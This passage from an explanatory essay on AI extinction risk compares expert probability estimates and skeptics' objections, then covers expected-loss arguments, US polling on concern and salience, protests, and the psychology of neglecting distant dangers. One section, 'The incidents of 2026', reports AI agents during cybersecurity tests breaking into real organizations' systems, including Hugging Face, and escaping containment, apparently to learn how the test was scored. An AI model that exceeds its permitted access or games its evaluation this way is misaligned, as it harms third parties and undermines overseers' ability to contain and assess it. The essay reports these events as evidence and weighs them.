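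Prominent individuals tend to give higher estimates than those in the surveys. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he said nobody knows how to estimate it. Hubinger gives more than 10 percent for the same period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 percent, but for a catastrophe to civilization, which some people might survive. Yudkowsky gives no percentage and expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

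People often quote these figures together as though they measured one thing. A 10 percent chance in every decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century, so Hinton's figure is far more alarming than the survey median of 5 percent, which had no time limit at all. (Hinton did not say that the chance would stay constant, and it might not.)

Such numbers can also change without any new facts about AI. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk that Soares gave about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent in about an hour. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges. The average rose by only six points, and most people did not change their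 answer. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study. But among those who had heard little about the subject before, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People can reasonably change their minds after hearing a good argument, but the results do show that these estimates depend on which arguments a person has heard lately.

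### The skeptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, because no agreed model or base rate supports them. Astronomers have both. They use the theory of gravity to calculate an impact probability from observations, and craters and past sightings show how often objects of a given size arrive. Nobody has a tested theory for calculating, from facts about an AI, the chance that it will kill everyone, and there are no earlier superintelligences from which to estimate a base rate.

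No one can check who is good at making such estimates, either. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can count the rainy days and see whether there were about ten. Human extinction could happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecasts. As long as humanity survives, estimates of 10 percent and 0.1 percent will both look right, although one is a hundred times the other. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and that experts on a subject have often forecast poorly. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the same methods as Hinton but criticizes the warnings, calls the percentages gut feelings.

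This argument is strong against anyone who treats 5 or 10 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't justify a low number over a high one, because 0.1 percent isn't based on a model either. Humanity's survival so far, which some skeptics cite, does little to support a low number, because people can only ever look back on a past in which humanity survived, and that past contains no machines more capable than people.

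Other skeptics doubt that superintelligence is coming, or that it would behave as the warnings suppose. Many AI researchers have shared part of this doubt. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers about a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems take over research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 46 percent thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. A year later Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven traits some leading AI systems would have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to most arguments that AI could cause human extinction, was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not.

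Doubts about timing look weaker than they did then. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task moved 13 years closer. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems have since become able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. These errors give reason to doubt confident claims that superintelligence is far away. They don't show whether a superintelligence would harm people, which is the part of the danger claim that the surveys leave most uncertain.

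### The incidents of 2026

Astronomers changed their minds about 2024 YR4 because they kept observing it. The closest thing to an observation of the danger from AI came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

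This is evidence for some steps in the argument. Large numbers of agents worked together towards something their developers had not asked for and got past barriers meant to contain them, and their victims included real companies. People who assumed that AI systems would stay inside a test were wrong. The apparent motive also fits an old worry in alignment research, that a system will pursue its score and disregard what people wanted.

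The incidents are much weaker evidence of an extinction risk. The agents did not try to kill anyone, and they did not keep control of anything important once people noticed them. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, concluded in 2026 that deployed systems could not take control of humanity. Hubinger also thinks present chatbots pose a low extinction risk. He worries about a superintelligence that would emerge if AI systems improved their own successors, and no incident so far has involved a superintelligence.

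How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for extinction than in one that is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for it. The odds then rise from 5 to 95 to 10 to 95, so the new estimate is about 9.5 percent. If such incidents are just as likely in a world that will learn to control its machines, because engineers learn from early failures, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. For an asteroid, the equivalent likelihoods can be calculated from physics, and all three centres accept them. People who disagree about AI also disagree about how likely the incidents are in each world, so the same incident can leave their estimates as far apart as before.

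### Acting on an uncertain figure

People who take the danger seriously can accept most of the skeptics' case and still want to act. A probability that nobody knows may still be high, so uncertainty doesn't justify taking the risk. Hinton told the BBC that people don't know what is going to happen and "should obviously be cautious".

Expected loss, the probability of a danger multiplied by the harm it would do, makes this argument more exact. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from extinction is very large even at probabilities that most people would call small. The last column gives the benefit of a measure that lowers the probability by a tenth, for example from 10 to 9 percent.

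| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths avoided by lowering the chance by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million |

For comparison, suppose 2024 YR4 would have killed a million people by striking a large city. At the 1 percent threshold, its expected toll was at most 10,000 deaths, which was enough to trigger a notification to every government in the world. Even at a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected toll from AI is 800 times as large.

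The expected loss can be large even if we don't know which row is right. Someone who thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally plausible should use the average, about 5 percent, which means around 400 million expected deaths, nearly all of them from the 10 percent estimate. A skeptic can fairly reply that the range was arbitrary, since someone who considered only 0.0001 and 0.1 percent would get an average of about 0.05 percent, a hundred times lower.

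Philosophers have a more general objection to such sums, which they call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. However improbable his story is, he can name stakes large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet, so anyone who decided by such sums alone could be talked out of any amount of money. The objection is strong when the chance is one in a trillion but weaker when it is 1 or 5 percent, because people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The objection would apply to AI only if the true probability were minute, and the skeptics themselves argue that nobody can know what it is.

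A more practical weakness of the sum is that it leaves out the harm a measure might do. Imagine a long pause in AI development that would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth but would also delay new medicines, causing ten million deaths. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the pause is well worth it, because it avoids 80 million expected deaths. If the chance is 1 percent, the pause avoids only eight million and does more harm than good. The decision depends on a number that nobody can supply, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies. A measure could also increase the danger, for instance if careful companies stopped and careless ones went on, and then a higher estimate of the danger would be no argument for it.

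A measure that requires little sacrifice is worth taking in every row of the table, which may explain why AI researchers agree about some measures and not about others. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent wanted it slower, 38 percent wanted it faster and the rest preferred the current speed.

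The space agencies also acted sooner on cheap measures than on expensive ones. They notified governments once the chance of impact reached 1 percent, because a notice costs almost nothing, but put off planning a mission until telescopes had seen more. Waiting was sensible because they could count on better observations years before the possible impact. Nobody can promise such early evidence about AI. If Hubinger is right about how a superintelligence would emerge, the decisive evidence might not arrive until the superintelligence exists, when it could be too late to act on it.

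## Whether the public is indifferent

When the two astronomers announce the comet on breakfast television, the public barely reacts. The neglect claim holds that people respond to AI in much the same way. But people can neglect a danger in several ways. They may feel no concern about it, even when a pollster asks. They may be concerned but give it little salience, meaning that they rank it far below other issues. Or they may take no action, such as voting on it, protesting or giving money to a campaign. American polls show that a large part of the public has been concerned since at least 2023, so the claim that the public is indifferent has to rest on evidence about salience and action.

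### What Americans say when pollsters ask

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
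| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

YouGov (2023) got the first figure by surveying 20,810 adults soon after the open letter calling for a pause put the danger in the news. YouGov found slightly less concern that November. The lowest figure came at the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, so concern fell by ten points while AI was improving quickly. People's answers seem to follow the news at least as closely as the technology. But the concern does not come mainly from people who know nothing about AI, since 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about it were concerned in the same end-of-2024 poll. YouGov (2025) then recorded a rise from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025. Part of that rise could be chance, since the June poll had a margin of error of about four points.

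By September 2026 the answers depended much more on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Liberals have since become far more worried, while conservatives have hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar split with a broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of all adults have said so every year since 2023. But the share rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in June 2026 among liberal Democrats, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew did this survey three months before the warnings that filled the news in September 2026, so those warnings cannot have started the split.

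American opinion on AI risk has not divided as sharply as opinion in the film, where some people end up denying that the comet exists. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The gap between the parties is wide, but more than four in ten conservatives tell YouGov that they worry about AI ending humanity.

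### Why the polls on extinction disagree

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and a researcher left Anthropic over the danger. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters and Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69 percent said they had followed the news of these calls. Other pollsters asked about human extinction in the same few weeks and got very different results.

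| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICO and Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

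A journalist could use these polls to report that 73, 63 or 33 percent of Americans fear extinction. The 73 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked how concerned people were about extinction, not how likely they thought it was. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance can reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die, while someone who thinks it likely but centuries away may not be concerned at all.

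The figures also depend on which answers a pollster adds together. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gets its majority by including the people in POLITICO's poll who called the risk moderate. Without them the total is 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who told Ipsos a few weeks later that the risk was high. In both polls, then, about a third of Americans consider the risk large, and the polls differ mainly in how they treat moderate answers.

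Ipsos also had respondents rate extinction alongside other possible consequences of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last of the risks reported. When people rate extinction alongside something as familiar as hacking, they may reserve "high risk" for things they have already seen happen, but they cannot do this when a pollster asks only about extinction.

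None of these questions gave a time frame. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes POLITICO describing its own result as the share who say AI could destroy humanity "one day". The 17 percent who called this almost certain may have had any date in mind, so their answer cannot be compared with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade.

Some of the answers are probably not firm beliefs. In early 2026, 41 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In June 2025, 43 percent had said the same about AI. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The difference is small enough to be chance, but including nuclear weapons and every other invention should have raised the figure noticeably. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022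 were similarly inconsistent, giving a higher probability to a narrower event than to a broader one.

The September news probably raised the figures, but there is little sign that it greatly changed people's general view of AI. In the Reuters and Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change within the poll's margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March.

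Polls also leave some doubt about what people fear. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, though most people worried about both. Tegmark's asteroid stands for a superintelligence that nobody controls, but some of the 73 percent who worry about human survival may be thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments using AI.

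### Support for slowing down

Americans also tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing it would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 percent said so. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed the companies down.

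Support for stopping altogether is lower and depends on what other options a pollster offers. When POLITICO asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48 percent preferred a pause and 31 percent preferred continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing probably want something in between. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down POLITICO's result by vote in the 2024 election. Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28 percent, and even Trump's voters preferred one, by 44 to 40 percent.

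Competition with China complicates this. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. Yet CBS found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does. The same person could hold both views. The polls do not show which goal that person would give up if the two conflicted, which is the choice a government would face.

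Even so, a public that supports restrictions by such margins is very different from the one in the film. If the film's public had answered this way, President Orlean would have gained votes by letting the mission to deflect the comet continue.

### How high the danger ranks

A poll question makes people think about a subject for a few seconds. To measure salience, pollsters ask respondents to name or choose the issues that matter most to them, so that respondents weigh AI against everything else.

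A survey for the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI off their list.

Subtracting that quarter from the 27 percent leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Another 4 percent named AI but did not think extinction likely, which is about one in eighteen of the voters who held that view. Rounding makes these fractions rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter considered it a top issue.

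This is the best evidence that the public neglects AI risk, because it doesn't depend on how great the danger really is. These voters say AI will probably kill everyone, and they still rank it below other things. But a poll can't show which of two explanations is right. They may believe the danger is real and push it aside, as the comparison with the film suggests. Or they may have chosen "likely" because it is an easy answer to give in a survey, without ever believing it the way they believe their rent is due.

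A low rank also doesn't necessarily mean that voters are indifferent to AI. Each voter could name only two issues, and one who could not afford groceries might reasonably name two economic ones. A voter who sees no candidate offering to do anything about AI also gains little by naming it.

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 came after the September warnings, so they could have shown whether AI had become more important to voters. CBS News (2026) reports that when voters in its exit polls chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, though Republicans put immigration second. Most voters surveyed by More in Common, an organization that studies political division, ranked the cost of living first, according to The National Memo's *Poll* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran, but CBS found that voters cared less about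 the war than about the cost of living.

These elections were a poor test of opinion about AI. Roughly six in ten voters told CBS that Trump was a factor in their House vote, and an exit poll with a fixed list of issues cannot measure concern about an issue that isn't on the list. Still, the results suggest that the September warnings had not made AI a top issue in American politics within two months.

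AI did affect the campaign in a more local way. The Straits Times reports that neighbors angry about noisy data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, put pressure on politicians before the vote. In the October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building more data centers. A September Associated Press poll, described by Common Dreams, found that about 60 percent favored limits on new ones, whatever their party. Many people evidently care about AI as a political issue, but a data center that raises their electricity bill gives them a reason to go to a council meeting and a result they can see.

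### Evidence from outside the United States

Much less is known about other countries. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025 in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. The United States was the subject of 28 percent of them, and no other country reached 10 percent. They were surprised that researchers had almost never asked about AGI in empirical studies. The largest group, 39 percent, dealt with AI in general, and many of the others dealt with a particular field such as security or healthcare. Commercial polls are therefore the main source on public views about extinction, and polling companies choose their questions partly to suit the news.

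YouGov has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, which tests how AI ranks against other dangers. In each of several Western countries, only 9 to 16 percent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent included nuclear war. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans such a question in August 2025, nuclear war was also far ahead, with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent and a pandemic with 26 percent. These answers are compatible with the much higher figures for concern, because someone who worries about more than three dangers can still choose only three. In April 2023, YouGov had found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

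British opinion moved in the same direction as American opinion after the September warnings. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* within days.

### Protests

Protests against AI in Britain have been small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the biggest the country had seen, a march in London in late February 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and a newer group called Pull the Plug led it past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. About 300 people were there at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. A PauseAI protest the summer before had attracted only a few dozen. Some people came for reasons other than extinction, such as worries about jobs, art or democracy, or the view that people mostly use AI for frivolous things.

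The London march of November 2026, which Common Dreams calls the March Against AI Extinction, had a narrower theme. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* says that hundreds of people took part and quotes several who feared extinction or a loss of human control. That figure is too vague to show whether the movement had doubled since February or had not grown at all. In the months between the two marches, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies had asked for a slowdown, but the November march still drew only hundreds.

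London regularly sees demonstrations far larger than PauseAI's march in February. In *Half a million gather in London for biggest anti-far right demo*, Henrys puts attendance at a far-right rally in September 2025 at 110,000 to 150,000, hundreds of times the turnout at PauseAI's march.

A small protest does not prove that the rest of the public is indifferent, since most people never march for anything and PauseAI has existed only since 2023. Attendance also leaves out people who give money or write to a politician. But marching is a better measure of commitment than answering a survey, because it takes up someone's Saturday, and very few people have marched over AI risk.

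### Whether information changes minds

People might rank the danger low because they have never heard a proper argument for it. The Harvard study by Kestin and Soares is a small test of this. The event on 11 March 2026 began with a 13-minute talk by Soares. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, but only 89, about half, answered both surveys.

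Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal about it. The experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, though only two of them changed their answers. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 on a scale of one to five, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. They became surer within an hour about a question that divides specialists, so some of that confidence may have come from hearing one persuasive speaker.

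The audience was far from typical. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 93 percent agreed before Soares spoke and 96 percent afterwards. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. People who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be interested in its argument already. Some may also have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

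The study suggests that people new to the topic will take the danger more seriously when someone explains it to them. But Kestin and Soares measured opinions on a single evening and did not test whether anyone later ranked AI above the cost of living or joined a march. Their result is about concern, which is already widespread among the American public.

Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, told people they should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about their own technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, which fits the widening gap between the two groups in YouGov's polls. Distrust of the messengers is part of the problem, since 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. POLITICO found that about half of Americans thought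 the leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought they were advertising their products.

Engagious also found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support for restrictions without convincing everyone that extinction is likely. Jain's poll suggests that convincing people of this would do little to change how important the issue is to them.

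### Indifference in 2023 and in 2026

When Tegmark published his essay in April 2023, nearly half of Americans had already told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. His complaint about denial and mockery may have been fair to make about politicians and commentators, but what ordinary people said did not show indifference even then. Indifference better describes how they ranked AI against other issues. If only 6 percent of voters counted AI among their top two issues in mid-2026, after three more years of rapid progress, the share in 2023 was probably no higher.

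By late 2026 it had become harder to call the public indifferent. Most Americans had followed the calls for a slowdown, about a third considered the risk of extinction large, and many more people wanted slower development than opposed it. The public still resembled the one in the film in that people gave the danger low priority when they voted, and only a few hundred turned up to march. A politician who proposed to restrict AI could expect most voters to approve, but one who did nothing had little reason to fear losing an election over it.

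## Why people and governments put off distant dangers

About a quarter of the American voters in Jain's poll thought AI would probably end humanity but left it off their list of top issues. According to the explanation claim, this kind of response comes from bias, distraction and vested interest. Psychologists and political scientists explain the bias and distraction more generally, in work done mostly without AI in mind. They argue that people and governments respond poorly to any danger that builds slowly and lies in the future. Several mechanisms could cause this, and some have much better evidence than others.

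### Imagining what has never happened

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works fairly well for common events, which are easy to remember, but fails for events that have not happened yet. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined (with Darren McKee)* (2023), host Spencer Greenberg imagines a village beside a lake that has not overflowed in living memory. The possibility of a flood has never occurred to the villagers.

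Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody can remember one. McKee, who wrote a book about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks that when people cannot imagine something, they come to believe it cannot happen. His example is The Economist's preview of 2020, published in late 2019, which did not mention a pandemic. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an editor can reasonably leave out an event that is unlikely in any one year.

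Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found that people who had been through a disaster did not favor preparation more than others did. They asked each of 2,618 American citizens to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and helping victims afterwards, and to say how they would vote on a flood-control dam. The result was the same whether they used people's own accounts of disasters or records of extreme weather where people lived. Even people who expected a disaster in their own county were not significantly more willing to prepare. This suggests that availability is not the main obstacle, since if it were, living through one disaster should make people keener to prepare for the next.

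In his Slow Boring essay on the film, Yglesias was shocked that COVID-19 had not made more people care about the next pandemic. President Biden supported a $60 billion plan for defense against biological threats, but Congress left it out of two much larger spending bills. A vivid memory of a disaster is evidently not enough to make people prepare for another, so the lack of any past human extinction can only partly explain why people put off dealing with that risk.

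People also have trouble imagining growth that speeds up. Suppose an AI system can do 1 percent of the tasks in some job, and the share doubles every year. After four years it can do 16 percent, and it has looked nearly useless for most of that time. If the doubling continues, it will be able to do the whole job in less than three more years. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 15 percentage points every four years will think it needs another 22.

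McKee thinks this makes the pace of AI hard to grasp, even for people who have heard the explanation. But the example works only if the doubling continues. An epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, and a person who expects every steep curve to keep rising will overestimate the ones that level off.

### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger leaves them less worry for others. If she is right, voters who can't pay their rent may worry little about superintelligence.

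COVID-19 let researchers test whether a new worry displaces older ones, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in 2019 and 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had displaced their concern about climate change. But Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh looked at Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found fewer posts about climate change when COVID cases and deaths were higher. Both results could be right, because a person can stay just as worried about something while talking about it less. In that case, people run short of attention rather than worry, which would fit the American polls on AI, where concern is high but salience is low.

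Governments also seem to have limited attention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that federal spending on preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. They thought a shift towards terrorism explained the fall. But total spending on preparedness rose to $3.55 per person, including grants to firefighters, most of which were related to terrorism.

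Attention also fades when nothing new happens. Late in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The second survey counted only one concern per person, which exaggerates the fall but probably does not account for most of it.

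### Waiting for someone else to react

People who are unsure whether something is dangerous often look at how others are behaving. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Yudkowsky reports in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that students who were alone reacted to the smoke 75 percent of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

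The groups did far worse than their members would have done separately. If each student in a group of three independently had a 75 percent chance of reacting, all three would stay put less than 2 percent of the time. In the experiment, all three stayed put in five of the eight groups, or 62 percent. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read about several later versions of the experiment and considered the effect unmistakable.

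Yudkowsky attributes the students' inaction to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, and takes their calm as a sign that all is well. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for going.

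Yudkowsky argued that no single development would act as an alarm for AGI, making it socially safe for everybody to worry at once, and that people who waited for one would still be waiting when it was too late. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers detected an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who insisted it was too early to act should have a schedule for when to begin, and he suspected that most people who said this about AI had none.

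Grace (2021), who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubted that alarms prevent this. She cited a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some had apparently been reluctant to leave before finishing or paying for their meals, though she was unsure how well the evidence supported this.

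People escape most dangers without a perfect alarm. Grace thought this usually happens because evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, each making it easier for the next. In her view, social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admitted that the process wasn't obviously enough to deal with AI.

Events have fitted her account better so far. Concern about AI grew over several years without one decisive event, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for slower development. The situation no longer resembles Latané and Darley's experiment, in which a student's companions did not react to the smoke. But Yudkowsky's argument would still hold if people reacted too late, and nobody can yet know whether they have.

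### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also give extinction a low priority because they do not see what makes it different from other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million. According to *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018), Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would also prevent all future generations.

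In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people a slightly altered version of Parfit's question. The participants were members of the public in Britain and the United States, and British students. They thought humanity should prevent its own extinction but, as Parfit had predicted, did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover.

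More people found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species instead of humans, and when they prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. When the victims are human, people apparently concentrate on the deaths and think less about the lost future. This is not necessarily an error, because someone who believes that morality concerns only people who exist, or who will exist anyway, has no reason to count the lost generations.

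This result explains little of the neglect by itself. A disaster that killed most of humanity would be far worse than anything in recorded history, so people who see extinction as just another disaster of that kind should still want a very large effort to prevent it. The estimates of expected deaths used to argue for acting on AI, which reach 800 million for a 10 percent chance of extinction, count only people alive now.

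### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a future loss less weight than a present one. If a loss L will happen in t years and the yearly discount rate is r, its present value is

PV = L / (1 + r)^t

A future loss counts for less than the same loss today because money can earn a return. At 4 percent interest, $676 invested today grows to $1,000 in ten years, so it would be wasteful to spend more than $676 now to prevent a $1,000 loss then. The table shows the present value of a $1,000 loss at three rates.

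| Discount rate | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905 | $742 | $370 |
| 4% | $676 | $308 | $20 |
| 7% | $508 | $131 | $1 |

The choice of discount rate makes a moderate difference to how much a loss ten years away counts today. It matters far more for a loss a century away, which counts for about 320 times as much at 1 percent as at 7 percent.

It is much less clear that anyone should discount deaths. A person who will be killed in thirty years loses as much as a person who will be killed today, and lives can't be invested to earn interest as money can. Even at a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a 10 percent chance of extinction in thirty years, with its 800 million expected deaths, would count as about 247 million deaths today. If the extinction were a century away, it would still count as 16 million.

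People may neglect the future out of ordinary impatience, without any calculation, whereas economists deliberately choose a discount rate. Bechtel and Mannino found some evidence of this impatience, because more patient people were more willing to pay for preparation. However, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) cites research in which people were much less inclined to dismiss uncertain future consequences in environmental policy than in their own finances. People who struggle to save for retirement may therefore still support public spending on protection such as sea walls.

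### What voters reward

Politicians have a further reason to delay if voters do not reward them for preparing. Healy and Malhotra studied this in the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in 3,141 counties. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

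Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes. When the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. In a separate nationwide calculation, they estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004 and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

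Healy and Malhotra compared later damage in counties that had received more or less preparedness money, and estimated that each dollar of this neglected spending prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Some of the benefit continues into later cycles, but it shrinks because flood walls decay and future savings are worth less. Assuming that preparedness loses 6 percent of its effect a year and that the interest rate is 4 percent, they put the total value of each dollar spent at about $15. They warned that this is an average. Governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so further spending would probably achieve less per dollar.

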